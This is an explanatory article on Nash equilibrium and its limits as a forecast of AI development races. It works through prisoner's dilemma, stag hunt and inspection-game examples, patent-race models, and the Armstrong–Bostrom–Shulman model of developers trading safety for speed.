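# Nash equilibrium as a forecast of AI development races, and its limits

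## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash defined it in 1950. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Security scholars have long used it to model arms races and nuclear deterrence, and newer work applies it to the companies and states that compete to develop AI. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause.

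To make a forecast with such a model, an analyst writes down what each developer wants, works out which combinations of choices are equilibria, and expects the developers to end up in one of them. Finding the equilibria is mostly arithmetic, but an analyst needs a reason to expect the developers to reach one, and Nash offered two arguments for expecting this.

### Two companies that race or pause

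Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are about equally close to the same breakthrough. Each can develop at full speed ("race") or hold back for safety ("pause"). The companies are the players, and race and pause are their strategies. In longer games a strategy is a plan for every situation the player might meet, but here each company decides only once.

The model also needs payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about and not only profit. If A's directors dread an accident, A's payoffs are already lower for outcomes that risk one. Someone who thinks the directors care more about safety than the payoffs reflect should therefore dispute the payoffs rather than the reasoning that follows from them.

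The last element is information, meaning what each player knows when it chooses. Here both companies know the whole table below, and neither learns the other's choice before making its own, though they may choose on different days. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing, so A's best response is to race. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so racing is again the best response. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is a best response whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so racing is dominant for B too.

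The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both companies to race. If both pause, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing instead. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, neither gains by switching alone, since its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because racing is dominant for both players, though both prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing. According to Holt and Roth (2004), *The Nash equilibrium*, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment with such payoffs at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, saw their numbers on a blackboard and made up the story of two prisoners for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, includes a harsher version without the story. Both players get 1 if they keep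 to their first strategy and −1 if they both switch, but if only one switches, that player wins 10 and the other loses 10. The only equilibrium is for both to switch, which gives each player −1.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. With different payoffs, the same two choices would form a stag hunt, where each company prefers to pause if its rival pauses, or a deadlock, where both companies prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause.

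### The formal definition

Write *s*ᵢ for a strategy of player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for that player's payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Let *s*\* be one such combination, and let *s*\*₋ᵢ stand for the strategies in it that belong to everyone except player *i*. Then *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(*s*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ).

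The left side is what the player gets if everyone keeps to the combination. The right side is what the player would get by switching to *s*ᵢ while everyone else stays put. For mutual racing, the condition for company A is 1 ≥ 0, and it holds for B in the same way. For mutual pausing, the condition would be 3 ≥ 5, which is false.

In this comparison, only one player changes strategy at a time. The definition doesn't compare mutual racing with mutual pausing, because neither company can make that change alone. An outcome that both companies dislike can therefore still be an equilibrium. The inequality also allows ties, so a player may have another strategy that would do equally well. Holt and Roth describe the definition as an "announcement test" in which, if all players announced their strategies simultaneously, nobody would want to reconsider.

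An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change from it could benefit one player without harming another. Mutual racing is not Pareto efficient, because moving to mutual pausing would raise both companies' payoffs from 1 to 3. The other three outcomes in the table are Pareto efficient.

Before Nash, the theory of games without enforceable agreements covered little beyond two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The race is not zero-sum, because the two companies' payoffs add up to 6 if both pause and to 2 if both race. The companies can both lose by racing, though each can also gain at the other's expense. Nash's definition covers such games because it does not restrict the payoffs or the number of players.

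### When no fixed choice is stable

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player settles on a single choice. In one example, a firm that has promised to follow a safety standard either complies or cheats, and a rival either checks on it or does not.

The firm gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 1 if the rival does not check and −3 if the rival checks and catches it. Checking lowers the rival's payoff by 1 but stops any cheating in time to prevent harm, so a rival that checks always gets −1. A rival that does not check gets 0 if the firm complies and −5 if it cheats. The firm's payoff is again listed first.

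| | Rival checks | Rival does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm cheats** | −3, −1 | 1, −5 |

If the firm is sure to comply, the rival doesn't check, because that saves the cost of checking. If the rival never checks, the firm cheats. Once the firm cheats, the rival wants to check, and once the rival checks, the firm wants to comply. So in every cell, at least one of them would do better by switching, given what the other has chosen.

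Nash's definition handles this by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, while a pure strategy is a single choice. A player with a mixed strategy ranks outcomes by expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. To solve the game, it is enough to know that a player will mix two choices only if both give the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would always choose the better one.

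If the rival checks with probability *q*, a firm that cheats expects −3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 4*q*, and a firm that complies gets 0. These payoffs are equal when *q* = 1/4. If the firm cheats with probability *p*, a rival that does not check expects −5*p*, and a rival that checks gets −1. These are equal when *p* = 1/5. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the firm cheats one time in five and the rival checks one time in four.

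The forecast is a set of frequencies. Over many such encounters, the firm complies unchecked in 60% of cases, complies under a check in 20%, and cheats undetected in 15%, while the rival catches it cheating in 5%. An analyst would need a series of comparable cases to test this forecast, because any single outcome is compatible with it.

In equilibrium, each player's probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs, because it must keep the other player indifferent. If the firm's loss from getting caught rises from 3 to 9, the firm still cheats one time in five, but the rival now checks only one time in ten, so undetected cheating rises from 15% of cases to 18%. Halving the cost of checks does reduce cheating, to one time in ten. The study of such games began with the arms-control and disarmament problems of the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995).

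John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, showed that one player's mixed strategy can represent the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. The theory therefore does not require a board of directors to choose at random. On Harsanyi's reading, the firm may already know whether it is going to cheat, and the figure of one in five describes its rival's uncertainty.

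*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. A finite model of an AI race therefore always has an equilibrium to use as a forecast. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium, or that real players would reach it.

### Why anyone would expect players to be there

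Roussel and colleagues use equilibrium to show which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, and they make no claim about what the other player will do. The definition of equilibrium does not include a prediction either. Using it to forecast an outcome requires some reason to think that players will reach the stable point.

Nash gave his two reasons in the last pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis and did not repeat them in his other publications. Most readers know them from the Nobel seminar *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), whose speakers quote them at length.

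One of them concerns ideal players who face the game once. Nash thought that a rational prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it, and that knowing it should give none of them a motive to act against it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last condition. Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast for the two AI companies. "Both will pause" fails because a company that believed it would race and collect 5. "A will race and B will pause" fails because B would race too if it believed the forecast. Of these forecasts, only "Both will race" gives neither company a reason to act against it.

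Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". Eric van Damme, one of the seminar's speakers, pointed out that it assumes that the players know both the game and its solution, and that there is only one solution. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company has a dominant strategy and does not have to predict what its rival will do, so the forecast that both will race depends much less on the players' knowledge than equilibrium forecasts usually do.

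The other reason, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, doesn't require players to understand the game's structure or reason about it. He imagined a large population of participants for each position in the game. Chance brings them together to play repeatedly, and they learn from experience which strategies give higher payoffs. If the share of each population using each strategy becomes stable, and participants have learned to use only the strategies with the highest payoffs, those shares form an equilibrium.

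In the race game, let *x* be the share of companies that pause. Against a randomly drawn opponent, a company that races has an expected payoff of 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*, and one that pauses has an expected payoff of 3*x*. Racing yields 1 + *x* more at every value of *x*, so experience always favors racing.

The economist Jörgen Weibull showed at the seminar, however, that if participants only copy strategies already in use, a population can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, if every company pauses, there is no racer to copy, so they all keep pausing until one tries something else. Weibull also showed that a resting point must be an equilibrium if it survives small disturbances of that kind, but he did not show that every population reaches one.

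Mass action seems a natural account of the inspection game if thousands of firms face the same checks every year. It fits a race at the frontier of AI poorly, because the leading developers are few, they know one another, and they have no large population of earlier races from which to learn the payoffs from racing to a decisive breakthrough. Using Nash equilibrium to forecast that race therefore depends mostly on the idealised argument.

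Holt and Roth offer another reading, in which an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement. If players who can talk reach an agreement that is an equilibrium, it needs no court or police, because each player wants to keep to it as long as the others do. Suppose A and B promise each other to pause. With the payoffs in the table, a company that trusts the other's promise can get 5 instead of 3 by breaking its own, so the agreement will not hold without enforcement. A fine worth 3 for any company that races would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2 and the payoff when both race from 1 to −2, making pausing dominant. As a forecast, this reading identifies which agreements would last if the players made them, but not whether they will make any.

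Predicting what players will do is different from advising them. Holt and Roth note that anyone who advises all the players at once has to recommend an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would do better to ignore the advice while the others followed it. But advice can be sound even if nobody takes it. If both companies paused tomorrow, racing would still be the correct advice for the assumed payoffs, but either the forecast that both would race or the payoffs themselves would be wrong.

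Advice to a single player can also depart from equilibrium altogether. If the firm in the inspection game learned that its rival checks only one time in ten, instead of one in four, it would expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from cheating and 0 from complying. An adviser who cared only about the firm's payoff would tell it to cheat every time, however often it cheats in equilibrium.

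## How a race model produces a forecast

Companies A and B race because the example gives them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. To forecast a real race, an analyst has to derive the payoffs from facts about it, such as the value of winning, the cost of going faster and the gap between the rivals. The analyst also chooses the players, their options and their information, then solves for the equilibrium. The last step, which economists call comparative statics, is to change one input at a time and work out how the equilibrium moves.

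Roussel and colleagues, for example, include only two states because few players have the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require. They reduce the contest to four inputs: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Anything else that matters to a government, such as an election, affects the forecast only if it changes one of these inputs.

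### Patent races and total effort

Economists developed this method for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined *n* identical firms that each decide once, at the start, how much to invest. An investment of *x* buys a success rate *h*(*x*), the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If the prize is worth *W*, the firm's rivals have a combined success rate of *a*, and the firm discounts the future at rate *r*, its expected profit is

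*W* · *h*(*x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

Each firm picks the *x* that maximises this expression, taking *a* as fixed. In equilibrium all the firms do so at once, and because they are identical, *a* is *n* − 1 times each firm's success rate.

Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, but the discovery still comes sooner because the extra firms more than make up for the reduction. He also found that each firm invests more than would be best for all of them together, because a firm that speeds up lowers its rivals' chance of winning and has no reason to take their loss into account.

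Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research as they go and stop once anyone succeeds. Leaving aside a fixed entry cost, expected profit becomes (*W* · *h*(*x*) − *x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*), where *x* is now a rate of spending. Adding rivals then makes each firm spend at a higher rate, because rivals shorten the time it has to pay, even though they still lower its chance of winning.

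The table shows how much this matters when *h*(*x*) is the square root of *x* per decade, the prize is worth 8, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Each column is scaled so that the result for a single firm is 100.

| Firms | Investment per firm, if paid at the start | Expected wait for the discovery | Spending rate per firm, if paid over time | Expected wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
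| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 53 | 212 | 34 |
| 5 | 53 | 27 | 321 | 11 |

Whether more firms raise or lower the forecast for each firm's effort depends on when the firms pay. The forecast that more firms mean an earlier discovery holds with either timing, as does Loury's finding of excessive investment. For example, when two firms pay at the start, each invests 88, although they would jointly do best at 49 each.

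Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that research may go too fast. However, Loury's optimum counts only the prize's value to the firms, so a discovery worth far more to the public than to its inventor could justify all the firms' effort, or more.

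### Leaders and laggards

Loury's model and others in its family assume that the time to a discovery follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless (Doraszelski 2003). A firm that has worked for ten years without success is therefore no closer to the discovery than one that started today, so past research doesn't affect how hard any firm works now.

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of success rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on research. The race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both kept going, the early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival. It would then never leave, and the late firm would have to quit at a loss.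 The late firm foresees this, so it drops out immediately, however small the head start.

This result depends on the late firm having no way to get ahead. If the research has two stages, a firm that trails in the first may still finish that stage first, and its rival may then quit. A delay in observing a rival's progress has a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. With either change, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up.

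In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers study how effort varies over a race in which the first player to reach the finishing line takes an indivisible prize. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and if competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

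*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added technological uncertainty to the race model. In it, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows, a pattern that economists later tested in laboratory races. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race between two firms in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). To apply these models to AI, an analyst must judge whether a developer that has fallen behind can still jump ahead, perhaps through a research breakthrough. If it can, a small lead suggests fierce competition, but if it can't and there is only enough profit for one developer, even a small lead suggests that the laggard will leave.

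### A race in which speed costs safety

In a patent race, a firm spends money to move faster. An AI developer might also gain speed by skipping precautions, and an accident that results could harm its rivals and everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this possibility. It first appeared as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

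In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk because those teams never finish their AIs.

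A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The name "enmity" is a little misleading, because *e* depends on the fear of disaster as well as on hostility. It is the highest chance of disaster a team would accept to replace a rival's safe win with its own attempt. Suppose a company values its own safe win at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −4. If these values are rescaled so that a disaster counts as 0 and the company's own win as 1, the rival's win is worth 0.8, so *e* is only 0.2, even if the company intensely dislikes its rival.

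Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's lead in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*₁, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s*₁ − *D*. Its payoff from barely overtaking is therefore about *s*₁ − *D*, the probability that its own AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*₁. So it gains by overtaking if

*s*₁ − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*₁, which simplifies to *s*₁ > *D*/*e*.

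The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1, without tempting the follower to pass. With a lead of 0.2 and ties going to the leader, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the middle row, neither the leader nor the follower gains by changing its safety level alone. The leader gets 0.4. If it took slightly more care, the follower would win with safety of 0.2, and the leader would get half of that, 0.1. The follower gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, and would get slightly less if it cut its own safety enough to win. Riskier pairs of safety levels, such as 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, also meet Nash's definition, but in those the follower has cut its safety so far that it would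 rather lose than win. Armstrong and colleagues use *D*/*e* as the leader's safety level.

Teams might also reach the equilibrium without working it out in advance. Suppose enmity is 1 and both teams begin with full precautions. The follower cuts its safety level to just under 0.8 to take the lead, the leader cuts its own slightly to regain it, and the follower cuts again. Each cut is small and makes sense as a reply to the last one. The process stops when the follower has no precautions left to drop, which leaves the leader at 0.2. With enmity of 0.5, it stops earlier, because once the follower reaches 0.2, it no longer gains by going lower.

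### What the teams know

The two-team calculation takes the lead as given. To compare how teams behave when they know more or less about each other's capabilities and their own, Armstrong and colleagues suppose that each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. The larger *μ* is, the more capability tends to decide the race and the less a team can gain by taking fewer safety precautions. They solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

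A team that knows nothing about capabilities, not even its own, has to weigh the average gain from lowering its safety against the average loss. If it lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. But the team also takes an additional risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss and dividing by *ε* gives *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

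If a team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones. If everyone's capabilities are known, the winner's safety is *D*/*e* as before, where *D* is now the gap between the top two teams. The overall risk is then an average over the gaps that chance might produce. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these risks of disaster.

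| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them, a result that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. When all capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts corners if another strong team is close behind, and two teams are close together much more often than all of them are weak. For large *μ*, the risk falls in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ in the private case but only to 1/*μ* in the public one. With two teams, doubling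 *μ* cuts the private risk to a quarter and the public risk to about half.

Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though. In the third row of the table, where enmity and *μ* are both low, it reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. A leader that can see its lead can give some of it up to take precautions, and at *e* = 0.5 each point of lead allows two points of safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing in such cases and more secrecy where capability or enmity is high, but they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

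These results are a weak basis for advice on what developers should publish today, because each team in the model sets its safety level once and keeps it until someone wins. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a lab might greatly increase its precautions if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous. Learning about its own progress could then make a team more careful. The effect of information about rivals can also reverse when developers can respond to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

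The effect of adding teams depends on what each team knows. If teams know no one's capability, or everyone's, adding teams never lowers the risk and usually raises it. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% under public knowledge. But where each team knows only its own capability, the risk drops from 3% to 1%, because with five teams the best of them is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still favour encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

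### Directions and levels

The model of Armstrong and colleagues forecasts both directions of change, such as less enmity leading to less risk, and levels of risk, such as 80%. Forecasting a level requires the analyst to know much more. To get 80%, the analyst has to know that *e* is 1 and that the lead is 0.2, which means that the follower would have to give up a fifth of all possible precautions to catch up. Benchmark scores can suggest which company is ahead, but they don't measure its lead in units of safety.

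The levels also depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team would cause one only half the time, the probability of disaster becomes (1 − *s*)/2. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader still ends up at a safety level of 0.2, and the risk falls from 80% to 40%. But with enmity of 0.2, the risk rises from zero to 40%. A follower that overtakes a fully safe leader now succeeds with probability 0.9, which is better than the 0.8 it gets by letting the leader win. It therefore competes, and both teams cut their precautions until the follower has none left.

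Even with this change, more enmity never reduces the risk, and a larger lead never increases it. Roussel and colleagues, whose model has different choices and payoffs, also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Their model includes a specific level of risk too, a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, but they based that number on expert surveys, so it is an input to the game rather than a result.

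Predictions about the direction of an effect are safer to use because an analyst can often get them right without knowing the exact inputs. Even so, Lee and Wilde reversed Loury's prediction about each firm's effort by changing when firms pay, and the effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. Reinganum (1984) asked in *Practical implications of game theoretic models of R&D* whether patent-race models, which share many assumptions, yield any testable hypotheses. A predicted direction deserves more trust if it holds in models that differ in their details. By that standard, there is a fair case that reducing the losses from finishing second would make an AI race less dangerous, but a much weaker case that keeping developers ignorant of each other's progress would.

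## Which game an AI race is, and how the forecast depends on it

In a model with two developers who can each race or pause, the analyst has to rank four outcomes for each developer: both pause, both race, only that developer races, or only its rival races. These rankings determine which game the developers are playing, and therefore the forecast.

| Game | Payoffs for each player, best to worst | Equilibrium forecast |
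|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both pause, both race, pause alone | Both race |
| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both pause, pause alone | Both race |
| Stag hunt | Both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone | Both pause, or both race |
| Harmony | Both pause, race alone, pause alone, both race | Both pause |

In a stag hunt, the two middle payoffs can come in either order. The payoffs in Harmony can also come in other orders, as long as pausing is the better reply whether the rival pauses or races.

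Companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 5, they would be in a stag hunt. If, in addition, racing together were worth −1 instead of 1, they would be in a harmony game. If racing alone were still worth 5 but racing together were worth 4, they would be in a deadlock. Both companies would race in a deadlock, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would turn down an enforceable agreement to pause, because each prefers both racing to both pausing.

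The same contest can be a deadlock in the short run and a dilemma in the long run. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player gets 2.4 for being the only one to skip precautions, 2 if both skip them, 1 if neither does and 0.6 for being the only one to take them. Each round is a deadlock because both players get more when both skip precautions than when neither does. But players who skip precautions build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always take precautions expect 59 each, while two who always skip them expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk is above about 13%, both would do better if both took precautions.

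### Payoffs from the risk of catastrophe

A simple model shows how the risk of catastrophe can change the game. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, nobody builds the dangerous system, and each company's payoff is 0. A company that races alone is sure to win. If both race, each wins half the time, and the loser's system is never used. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and each company then loses *D*. Otherwise, the winner gains *W* and its rival loses *W*.

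A company that races alone gets *W* with probability 1 − *p* and −*D* with probability *p*. If it pauses while its rival races, it gets −*W* instead of *W* when the system is safe. If both race, the equal chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe. The company's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
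| **Company races** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if racing alone pays no more than 0, which means that *pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*p* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good (*D* = 9*W*), the threshold is 10%. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the payoffs are as follows.

| Probability of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
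|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Borderline |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt |

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every row. If the rival races, a company that races too gets (1 − *p*)*W* more than one that pauses, which is a gain at any *p* below 1. The company faces a risk of *p* whatever it does, because somebody will build the system anyway. Racing only improves its chance of winning in the case where the system turns out to be safe. A higher risk can therefore make a mutual pause stable, but it can't rule out a race in this model.

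### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

People who expect a race usually stress the danger of coming second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him as capturing the essence of a view that it rejects. The paper identifies four assumptions behind the view: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, is feasible soon; that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else; that a nation's security depends on who controls it; and that a rival is racing or probably will.

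These assumptions explain why a state would not want to pause alone, but a state in a stag hunt would not want to either. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state must also prefer racing alone to a pause that both sides keep. This requires the benefit of winning to outweigh the risk of catastrophe even when the rival is holding back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The model assumes that one of two countries will build AGI. The first gets *V*₁ and the other gets *V*₂. Each chooses between accelerated development (racing) and slower "baseline" development with more attention to risk. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival races comes first with probability *x*, which is less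 than one half. If either country races, both lose *k* because of the additional danger.

A country that races alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost *k*. It gains by racing if

(0.5 − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂) > *k*.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.25. A country that races alone then gains 0.25 × 80 = 20, before subtracting the shared loss. If that loss is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 30, they are in a stag hunt. In both cases, a country does best to race if its rival is racing, because the rival has already caused the whole loss.

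Despite the report's title, then, the model produces a prisoner's dilemma only if the advantage of speed exceeds the shared cost. Even then, a pause can be stable if the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *q* be the probability that a round passes without AGI. Before AGI arrives, the countries also earn interim returns from ordinary AI products. If each country must keep to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

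((1 − *q*)/*q*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂) − *k*]

is less than the extra interim return that a country gets each round from mutual restraint, compared with racing alone. With an advantage of 20, a cost of 10 and a 90% chance that any round passes without AGI, mutual restraint has to pay only 1.1 more per round. If the chance is 50%, it has to pay 10 more.

Restraint is easier if countries can respond to what their rival has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both hold back until one races, and then both race until AGI arrives. Suppose that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that cheats gains its advantage of 20 only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts, but it is certain to incur the loss of 10. Cheating is therefore worse than holding back if the chance of AGI in any one round is below 50%.

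This threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification. It also depends on their assumption that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round. If AGI became more likely over time and both countries expected the pause to fail near the end, neither would have a reason to hold back earlier, since the race would come whether or not anyone had cheated.

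*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete. Only the last addition, an existential and systemic risk that accumulates, could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play thus makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, although it can support restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

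### The case for a stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argues that they imply states should not race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. A state that knew its rival was about to gain such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If the developer lost control of a system strong enough to overpower nuclear states, the system would threaten the developer too. Even if the developer kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country.

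Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. They argue that any non-negligible probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both the United States and China prefer not to build superintelligence, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

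That claim is too strong for states in general. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible. The claim is more plausible for the states that Katzke and Futerman have in mind, which want to survive rather than dominate others. Such a state gains little from its own victory, however much it fears its rival's, so it has little reason to break a mutual pause. If its gain from winning were 1 and its loss from a catastrophe were 90, the threshold would be about 1%. A government that wanted to use AI for "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have more to gain.

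Even a state that would rather not race may do so if it doubts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the second outcome just as disastrous, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. This fits their view that the race is a stag hunt, because a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both sides race. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how far they trust each other.

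Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by revising the payoffs in stages. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
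| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

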